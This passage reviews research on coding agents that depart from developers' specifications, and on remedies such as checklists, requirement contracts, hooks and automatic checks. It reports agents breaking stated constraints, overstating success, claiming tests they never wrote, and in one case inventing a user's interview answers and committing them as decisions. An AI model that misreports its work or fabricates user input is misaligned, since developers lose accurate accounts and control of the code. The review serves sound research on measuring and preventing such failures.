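The researchers count a failure, which they call an episode, only when the developer visibly pushes back, for example by correcting the agent or repeating an instruction. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes from the logs, discarded those that the quoted messages did not support, and labelled the remaining 16,118. People who checked a sample judged about 93% of the episodes genuine and 82% of the labels correct.

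The study distinguishes seven forms of failure. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms.

| Form | What the agent does | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an instruction that the developer stated literally | 38% |
| Misread intent | Interprets an open request in a way the developer did not want | 27% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Misstates what it has done or whether it works | 23% |
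| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstands existing code or blames a fault on the wrong cause | 12% |
| Overreach | Does something that the developer did not ask for | 10% |
| Execution error | Issues a malformed or misdirected command | 3% |

Constraint violations are the category closest to departures from a specification, since they include skipping a required step. But cases where the agent substitutes something else for what was requested can also fall under misread intent. For example, one developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and called it pagination. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page.

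In 27.56% of inaccurate self-reports (about 1,000 episodes), the agent claimed to have met a condition that the developer had set, although the log showed otherwise. These would have been silent departures if the developer had not caught them.

The researchers also label the cause of each episode. They attribute 15% of episodes to unclear instructions, 11% to the agent acting before looking at the project, 9% to it doing more than the developer asked, and 4% to it losing track of something from earlier in the conversation. They could not determine the cause of another 27% from the logs. The remaining two causes are the most relevant to whether agents follow specifications, and the next table compares them and two of the forms across the two settings.

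| Label | Kind of label | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Form | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Faulty implementation | Form | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Ignored a clear instruction | Cause | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Trained default overrode an instruction | Cause | 2.63% | 2.10% |

"Ignored a clear instruction" is a leftover category for cases where the agent received the instruction and the log doesn't show why it didn't follow it, so the label doesn't identify a cause. GPT-5.4 labeled a trained default as the cause only when there was some sign of one in the conversation. In one episode, for example, the agent joined two commands with "&&", as is usual in many command-line programs, but the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept this.

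A habit often leaves no such sign, so many of the unexplained cases may also come from defaults. The 2% to 3% figure is therefore weak evidence that default bias is rare.

### From episodes to sessions

All of these percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions. The 49.49% in the table means that about half of the complaints in command-line sessions were about a violated constraint.

The 20,574 sessions contained 16,118 episodes, or about 78 per 100 sessions, and about 30 of those 78 were constraint violations. Because one session can contain several violations, at most about 30% of sessions had one that the developer objected to.

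An estimated 41% or so of sessions had at least one episode of any form, assuming that this share, *p*, stays the same from one session to the next. A session had an episode 51.9% of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 33.6% of the time when it didn't. The estimate comes from solving *p* = 0.519*p* + 0.336(1 − *p*).

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in editors, but episodes are rarer there overall, at 0.051 per user turn compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each rate by the share of constraint violations gives roughly 2.5 violations per 100 user turns on the command line and 4.3 in editors. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so neither comparison shows that the setting itself matters.

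### Corrections and changes over time

1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) have a visible resolution. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer explicitly pointed it out. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The method makes it very likely that agents will appear to hardly ever correct themselves, because if an agent fixes a mistake before the developer objects, there is no pushback and usually no episode. Some of the other 90.67% of episodes may also have been resolved, since developers are less likely to confirm that something works than to report that it doesn't.

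Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user turns fell by about 0.8 each month. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations shrank. The researchers suggest that training may reward working code more than following constraints or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

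Constraint violations can make up a growing share of episodes even as agents violate constraints less often. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 5 per 100 turns while the share that are constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%, violations fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 turns.

The command line also accounted for more of the sessions in later months. Sessions there have fewer episodes per turn, but constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports make up a larger share of those episodes, so the shift could explain part of the growth in both. The growth in constraint violations holds within each setting. The growth in inaccurate self-reports is less certain because it is not statistically significant in either setting alone.

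### Pushback on half of all turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a growing public collection of sessions, which also supplied some of the logs for the study above. Developers contribute by turning on a logging tool made by the company Entire. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions. According to the paper's abstract at the time, developers pushed back or interrupted the agent in 44% of turns, and 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits.

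By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In Claude Code sessions, the only ones the pushback figures cover, developers now pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The share of agents' code that survived was 59.4%. These changes may not reflect a trend in agents' behaviour, because the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Within the September data, the pushback rate was also fairly stable from January on.

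The pushback rate in SWE-chat, nearly half of all turns, is far above the other study's 5 to 13 episodes per 100 turns, but the two studies count different things. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues count every message that resists, corrects or redirects the agent, including reports that something doesn't work. The other study combines repeated complaints about one problem into a single episode and counts only problems that materially held the developer up. The SWE-chat labels also contain errors. A small language model assigned them, and it correctly judged whether a message was pushback for 79 of 100 messages that people had labelled.

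Developers deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. In a check of 100 deletions, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases, so developers were mostly removing code rather than moving it. They may have deleted it because it used the wrong method, was an experiment, or was no longer needed, so code survival doesn't directly measure whether agents followed instructions.

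Code that survives may not follow the specification either. If a developer commits the program that groups complaints by shared words, all its lines count as surviving. Survival was higher in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code (65.0%) than in those where the developer and agent both contributed (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have written better code in the sessions with higher survival, or that the developers may have examined it less closely.

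Some of the worst sessions are probably missing from the collection. The logging tool links each session to a commit, so if a developer gives up and discards everything, the session may never appear. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If 20% of all sessions were missing and would have been rated zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

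### Severe cases of overstated success

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published in August by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to read whole sessions and look for overselling, which means making misleading, false or overconfident statements about the work. The model compared the agent's statements with evidence in the log, such as test results, instead of relying on the developer's reaction. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

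These rates cover only severe cases, in which the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into use. A statement that the agent had some reason to believe does not count as severe just because it was wrong. In one case that was not severe, an agent listed a link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although it could not see the page. The agent had written the link into the code and put the new version online, and the user could check the sidebar at a glance.

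One of the severe cases involved a prescribed step that needed human judgement. The procedure told the agent to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers, which other agents would then treat as fixed. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 calls returned no answer. The agent invented an answer to each question, recorded them as the user's decisions and committed the file. The user found out only from the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

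The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% is hard to interpret because the 0.1% is only about four sessions and the two collections cover different users, tasks and models. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found about 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions, ten times the rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat. Its rate is higher because it includes minor and honest errors and can count several in one session.

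### How each study would count the same session

An invented session shows how far these measures can diverge. A developer sends ten messages while an agent builds the complaint-sorting program, and three things happen:

- The agent groups complaints by shared words and reports, believing it, that the grouping works. The developer doesn't notice the problem.
- The agent uses a software library that the developer has forbidden. The developer objects, the agent removes only part of it, and the developer objects again.
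- The developer looks at the finished list, which is sorted by size as requested, and decides to have it sorted by date.

| Event | Pushback in SWE-chat | Episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by shared words | 0 turns | 0 | Probably not |
| Forbidden library | 2 turns | 1 | No |
| New sort order | 1 turn | 0 | No |
| Whole session | 3 of 10 turns | 1 | Probably not |

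The session has a pushback rate of 30%, one episode and probably no severe overselling. The agent departed from the specification twice, but the departure at the judgement step is probably not included in any of these three measures.

### Departures that nobody mentions

Developers may be more likely to object to problems they can see. Among the 20 topics that Baumann and colleagues identified in SWE-chat, work on user interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates, 74%. A developer can spot a misplaced button at once, while a wrong grouping rule takes longer to notice. But interface work might also be harder for agents, which would raise the pushback rate too.

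Even when developers notice a problem, they may fix it without mentioning it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined logging code, which records what a program does while it runs, in 4,550 sets of changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to this code, mostly without requesting a change in a review comment. Few of these repairs can have been responses to ignored instructions, because explicit instructions about logging were rare. But when developers did ask for logging, agents failed to comply 67% of the time.

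Chatbot conversations provide some evidence of how often users leave failures unmentioned. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong in some way, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common type of these unmentioned failures, much like a silent departure, the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user doesn't object.

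The 79% figure is probably too high for coding sessions. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they could not have complained about the answer there. In the longer conversations, the figure was 50%. Software development was also the topic most strongly associated with visible failures, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to users who can spot mistakes and tend to point them out.

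If developers left half of all constraint violations unmentioned, the true number would be 60 per 100 sessions instead of 30. If they left four out of five unmentioned, it would be 150. Nobody has measured the proportion that goes unmentioned for coding agents, and it probably differs between a ban on a library and a step that requires judgement.

Despite this, some uses of the data treat the absence of a complaint as approval. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat*, a web page that presents the data as a benchmark, scores an agent's response as accepted unless the developer's next message pushes back. An agent that hides a substitution well would score higher than one that admits it and gets an objection.

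Zhang had a model read the whole log, which avoids this dependence on the developer. Omissions are still hard to detect, because the model has to check everything the agent did to show that something was left out. For similar reasons, the Transluce study did not try to measure laziness.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* probably also misses some omissions because many of its logs show the chat but not the agent's edits and commands. The researchers reject claims that an agent never carried out an action if the chat alone can't establish it. Such claims made up 36% of the episodes they discarded.

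### Changes of mind

Pushback can also make agents look worse than they are, because the developer may have changed the request. Baumann and colleagues told their labelling model to count a message as a correction if it changes "requirements/direction/scope mid-task", and gave "on second thought, skip the tests" as one example. An agent that had written the tests as requested would have followed its instructions and still received pushback.

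It is unclear how much this inflates the rate. SWE-chat also labels each session by the user's main behaviour, and the label is "mind changer" for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code and 8.0% of the others. But this leaves out users who change their minds only once or twice.

Interruptions are also ambiguous evidence of ignored instructions. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and asked to start work, so it had not yet written the code. This action makes up only 0.1% of all agents' actions. Some of these developers may have been rejecting a plan that ignored their instructions, but others may have read the plan and realised they wanted something else.

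*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is stricter, because it counts an episode only when what the agent did doesn't match what the developer asked for or meant at the time. But a developer's intention can be hard to reconstruct, and some people work out what they want only after seeing a result they don't like. The developer who asked about pagination may have wanted page numbers from the start, or may have thought of them only after trying the scrolling page.

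The method in *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) can separate these cases, although it was developed to simulate users. For each of 89 recorded sessions, language models listed what the user wanted, what would satisfy each request, and what led the user to raise or drop it. If new information makes a user switch approaches, the models record it as a reason for dropping the original request. If the agent's work falls short of a request that still stands, they record an unmet criterion. Researchers could use the same distinction to exclude changes of mind from pushback rates.

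### No labels for how hard an instruction is to code

None of these datasets labels instructions by how hard they are to turn into code. SWE-chat labels each message's purpose, the kind of pushback, the user's behaviour and the session's success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* labels the form, cause, consequences and resolution of each episode. Its label for unclear instructions is of limited use here, because a clear instruction can still require judgement.

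Voria and colleagues came closest to such a label in their study of commits, where they marked whether a simple program could check each instruction. But some instructions, such as running a linter, are hard to check yet easy to carry out.

Labelling only the failures would not show which kind of instruction agents are more likely to fail at. Suppose developers give agents 1,000 simple rules and 20 judgement steps. The agents break 50 of the rules (5%) and depart from 10 of the judgement steps (50%). Judgement steps account for only 10 of the 60 failures, or 17%, although agents are ten times as likely to fail at them. If the developers notice 40 of the broken rules but only two of the departures from judgement steps, judgement steps make up just two of the 42 noticed failures, or about 5%. A study of complaints would then make judgement steps look like a minor problem.

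A better estimate would start from developers' instructions instead of their complaints. SWE-chat contains more than 229,000 user messages and links many of its sessions to the committed code. Researchers could select sessions that begin with a step-by-step specification, label each step as exact or requiring judgement, and check the committed code against every step, whether or not the developer objected.

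## Trials of remedies: checklists, checks and enforcement

Checking finished code against every step of a specification would show how often agents depart from it. It could also reduce departures, if the agent sees the results and has to fix the failures. Several research systems work this way, mostly on scientific papers. Other remedies specify the method an agent should use, or use ordinary software to block actions that break a rule.

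### A checklist drawn from the paper

*RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, August 2025) automates the checklist a careful programmer might use when code has to match a paper. A language model searches the paper for its main components, then for its settings, and then paragraph by paragraph for anything it missed. It splits what it finds into pass-or-fail criteria that each contain a single fact. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items leaves an average of 164 criteria per paper.

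An agent writes a first version of the program. A verifier compares the code with each criterion and explains every failure, a planner turns the failures into a list of changes, and an editor makes them. The cycle repeats up to four times.

RePro scored 62.6% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of PaperBench that grades the code but not the experimental results. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, scored 49.6% with the same model, o3-mini. RePro's first draft already scored 52.8%, so the checklist review explains only part of the 13-point lead. Four rounds of review added about 10 points, and a fifth lowered the score slightly. The researchers chose four rounds using the same 20 papers, so the gain may be a little overstated.

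The form of the checklist mattered too. The score fell to 55.9% without the paragraph-by-paragraph search and to 58.2% when one criterion could contain several facts. Even the full checklist included only 79% of the requirements that experts had written for the benchmark, and the verifier can't detect a departure from a requirement that isn't on its list. Most of the missing requirements were in figures or came from outside the main text.

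### A contract that lasts through the whole task

RePro's verifier looks for errors after the agent has written the code. A year later, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, had the agent work from the list of requirements while writing as well. They wanted to prevent programs that run but are unfaithful to the paper, for example because a generic training loop has replaced the paper's algorithm. Their system has four stages:

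1. **Prepare.** A language model extracts every passage that implies work in the code. It stores each as a record with an identifier, quotations from the paper and a list of duties. It also collects code from related projects, but the benchmark forbids using the paper's own code.
2. **Plan.** The system assigns each requirement to at least one file, attaches any useful related code, and then freezes the list. The researchers call the result a contract.
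3. **Generate.** The model writes one file at a time. For each file, it records which part of the code fulfils which requirement and lists the choices it had to infer.
4. **Repair.** A reviewer marks each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper, and a separate check runs the code. Each failure leads to a targeted repair. If the repairs run out, the failure stays in the final report.

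One record concerns Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method that discourages a network from forgetting its earlier training. Its formula is:

L_EWC = L_RL + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_RL is the ordinary training error, θ_i is one of the network's weights, θ*_i is its value before the new training, and F_i estimates how much the weight mattered for the old task. The record requires the program to calculate F from the earlier network, add the penalty, and set λ to 10,000 by default. A program without the penalty would still run and train the network, but the reviewer should mark the requirement as missing.

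The table shows average scores on PaperBench Code-Dev.

| System | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5 |
| ReproAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 |
| ReproAgent without requirements | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.6 |
| ReproAgent without related code | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.6 |

ReproAgent and DeepCode are effectively tied with Claude, each doing better on 10 of the 20 papers. With Gemini, ReproAgent clearly leads, and the complete system beat both reduced versions on every paper, although it attempted each paper only once. Hu and colleagues did not test the reduced versions with Claude, so it is unclear how much a stronger model needs the contract.

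Removing the requirements also removed the review that depends on them, so the loss of 14.1 points doesn't show whether the list or the check matters more. On one paper, about adapting image models with masks, the score fell from 53.8 to 21.3. The program still had a runnable framework, but it left out comparison methods and variants named in the paper. On another, about a widely used technique for solving physics equations, the score fell only from 61.3 to 53.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the usual implementation. If so, a contract helps most where the specification differs from that implementation, but they warn that a small drop can also mean that every version failed at the same difficult part.

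Two other systems show similar effects. In *TraceDev* (2026), removing the agent that traces requirements to code lowered a measure of the code's coverage from 54.8% to 39.9%. *CodeSpec* (2026) turns specifications into checks that a computer can run, and removing these checks lowered the share of tests passed from 70.7% to 62.6%. Removing only the checks on the program's structure lowered it to 66.6%, so checks on behaviour alone were less effective than both kinds together.

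### Telling agents which testing method to use

A user could also simply name the testing method to use. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), Luu asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust. The agents had the official specification but no internet access, and could not see the final tests. Most of the 30 set-ups added an instruction to use a particular testing method or tool, and one added nothing. Luu ran each set-up 160 times, half at medium effort and half at very high effort.

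The table compares eight of the instructions with giving none, by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

| Instruction | What the method involves | What the agents did | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | Proving that code matches a specification | Proved mostly trivial facts and nothing about the actual code | Lowest of all |
| Differential testing | Giving separate versions of a program the same inputs | Never built two full versions; made some smaller comparison in 135 runs | Lower |
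| Test-driven development | Writing a failing test before each piece of code | Had a failing test before most of the code in 67 runs, but rarely worked in small steps | Lower |
| Mutation testing | Planting faults in the code to see whether the tests notice | Mostly wrote ordinary tests | Lower |
| Fuzzing | Running the program on random inputs | Mostly used inputs that the program rejects at once | Lower |
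| Audit | Reviewing the code after writing it | Did so in 152 runs | About the same |
| Property-based testing | Checking general rules on many generated inputs | Used a suitable library every time, but mostly for simple checks | Higher |
| Luu's own short guide | Looking for likely mistakes and rechecking risky parts from scratch | Identified risky parts, but almost never rechecked them from scratch | Highest |

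No instruction clearly improved correctness. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" also ranked above no instruction, although Luu could not tell runs with it from runs without it, so small gains are probably chance. Property-based testing is the most promising exception. Agents told to use it all chose the library Proptest. Luu also tested an instruction that named Proptest, and both instructions scored well. The tests sometimes found real bugs.

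This is direct evidence on whether agents follow a prescribed method. They usually used the right tool but skipped the part that makes the method useful. With the library rstest, for example, they wrote ordinary tests and ignored its special features. Agents may also misreport what they did. Luu cites a programmer, Jamie Brandon, whose agents said they had written snapshot tests, which compare output with a stored copy, when they had written ordinary ones.

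Longer instructions did not solve the problem, although naming a method leaves more room for interpretation than a step-by-step specification. One published set of testing instructions clearly explains test-driven development. Agents read it in 153 of the 160 runs but ignored most of it and did not really follow the method. These instructions also concern how the agent works, so the results may not apply to methods that the program itself must use.

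Revising the prompt may help agents follow a specified method. For *TDD inside the agent loop*, a small trial at the consultancy Thoughtworks, the author revised the instructions until Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed test-driven development fairly well, though never perfectly. Following it did not produce better programs. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the programs without knowing how each was written, more often preferred those written without the method. The method also used about three to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The trial had only a few runs per task, but if following a method does not improve the result, a good result is poor evidence that the agent followed it.

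Wording can also affect compliance. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% of the time and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference.

### Enforcing rules in software

DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, argued in January 2026 that agents break rules because the rules "are not binding". An agent can read a file of rules and still skip a step, or store fixed positions for a Rubik's cube app instead of writing a solver. DAPLab proposes having agents extract the rules relevant to a task and the surrounding system enforce them.

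The post's own remedies don't go this far. In one, the agent writes its plan in a separate file, then tests and ticks off each step before starting the next. Because the agent ticks off the steps itself, it can tick one it has skipped. The post draws on experience with the coding tool Cline and gives no measurements.

Hooks are closer to real enforcement because they run regardless of what the model decides. *YUL* (2026) explains that a hook that runs before a tool call can block it. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again. Linters can similarly enforce rules about the text of the code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating those rules in the instruction file, where they may distract from more important ones. McMillan also suggests hooks that repeat a rule during long sessions, but did not test them.

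*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested enforcement on 300 programming tasks. Its system turned instruction files into 788 checks, which blocked forbidden commands and reported violations in the code. Agents running GPT-5.2 worked with these checks, with comments from a second language model, or with the instruction file alone.

| What the agent received | Final code with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
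|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks did not stop agents from solving the tasks, but the compliance figures favour the checks because Sharma used them both to guide the agents and to score the results. The checks also make mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed about 83% of a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code.

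A hook or linter can enforce a rule only if someone can write it as an exact test. Of the 788 checks, 93 are for rules that require understanding the code's purpose, such as not using another component's stored data directly. ContextCov uses a language model for these and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. Voria and colleagues also failed to get an accepted script for many instructions that had seemed checkable.

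Enforcement can also make an ambiguous rule stricter than its author intended. ContextCov interprets "Use pnpm", which names a package installer, as a ban on three rival tools throughout the project. That may be a reasonable default for installing packages, but to test strictly for "one repair would resolve both", the enforcement system would itself have to replace the judgement with some other rule.

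### Four remedies for the complaint procedure

Suppose a specification tells an agent to group two complaints if one repair would resolve both, and the agent instead writes a program that groups them by shared words. Four remedies could help, but only the checklist has been tested in a controlled trial that roughly fits this case.

| Remedy | What it could do here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist and review | Flag that the code never considers repairs | Tested on scientific papers, but not on judgement steps |
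| Worked pairs | Make the word-counting program fail | Reasonable proposal |
| Call to a language model | Put the judgement into the program | Reasonable proposal, with weak related evidence |
| List of approximations | Reveal the shortcut to the user | Reasonable proposal; ReproAgent includes a similar list but did not test it separately |

The checklist should contain the original sentence and list its duties separately, as ReproAgent's records do. One duty might be "decide whether one repair would resolve both complaints", and another "do not use similar wording as a substitute". Without the second, a reviewer could accept a function called `same_repair` that only counts words. The reviewer should also quote the lines of code that carry out each duty, so that the user can check the verdict.

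Worked pairs show the agent what the step means and also serve as tests. For example, the user could state that complaints A and B belong together and that C belongs with neither. The word-counting program fails this test at any threshold. But the agent could add a rule that "networks" and "wifi" mean the same thing, which would fix this pair and little else. The user should therefore hide some pairs from the agent, including some that describe one fault in different words and others that describe different faults in similar words.

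Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since even a good program will misjudge some pairs. Suppose the user hides 20 pairs and requires at least 18 correct answers. If errors are independent, a program that judges 95% of pairs correctly will pass about 92% of the time, and one that judges 80% correctly will pass about 21% of the time.

The user should write the pairs, or at least approve them. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, asked four agents to write checks for 291 requirements. Each check had to reject code that broke the requirement and accept code that met it. The best agent succeeded on 62.9% of the requirements. The agents could see an implementation while they worked. When the researchers secretly used a faulty one in 100 of the tasks, success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 52% to 21%. An agent that has already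 written the word-counting program may therefore write pairs that agree with the program even if it is wrong.

**A call to a language model** is the only one of the four that supplies the missing judgement. The specification could read, "For each pair, ask the model whether one repair would resolve both. Do not decide by keywords or a similarity score." It should also include a working example of a call, in case the agent lacks current documentation.

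A hook could check that the code contains the call, but not that the program uses the answer sensibly. Comparing every pair is also expensive, because 1,000 complaints make 499,500 pairs. An agent might reasonably decide to send the model only pairs that share several words, but this would exclude A and B, which share only one. To save money while staying closer to the specification, the program could first ask the model to describe the likely fault in each complaint, then compare only complaints with similar faults. The agent should report that this is still an approximation.

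**The list of approximations** should quote each original step, state what the code does instead, and give an example where the two would differ. A similar request to report conflicts worked well with Codex in Xu and Wu's experiment. But an agent that believes shared words reveal a shared fault won't report matching words as an approximation. The SATISFIX trial suggests that even when the agent knows about a shortcut, a direct question may not make it reconsider. The list mainly helps the user decide whether to accept a shortcut, so the user still needs the worked pairs to catch shortcuts the agent doesn't recognise.
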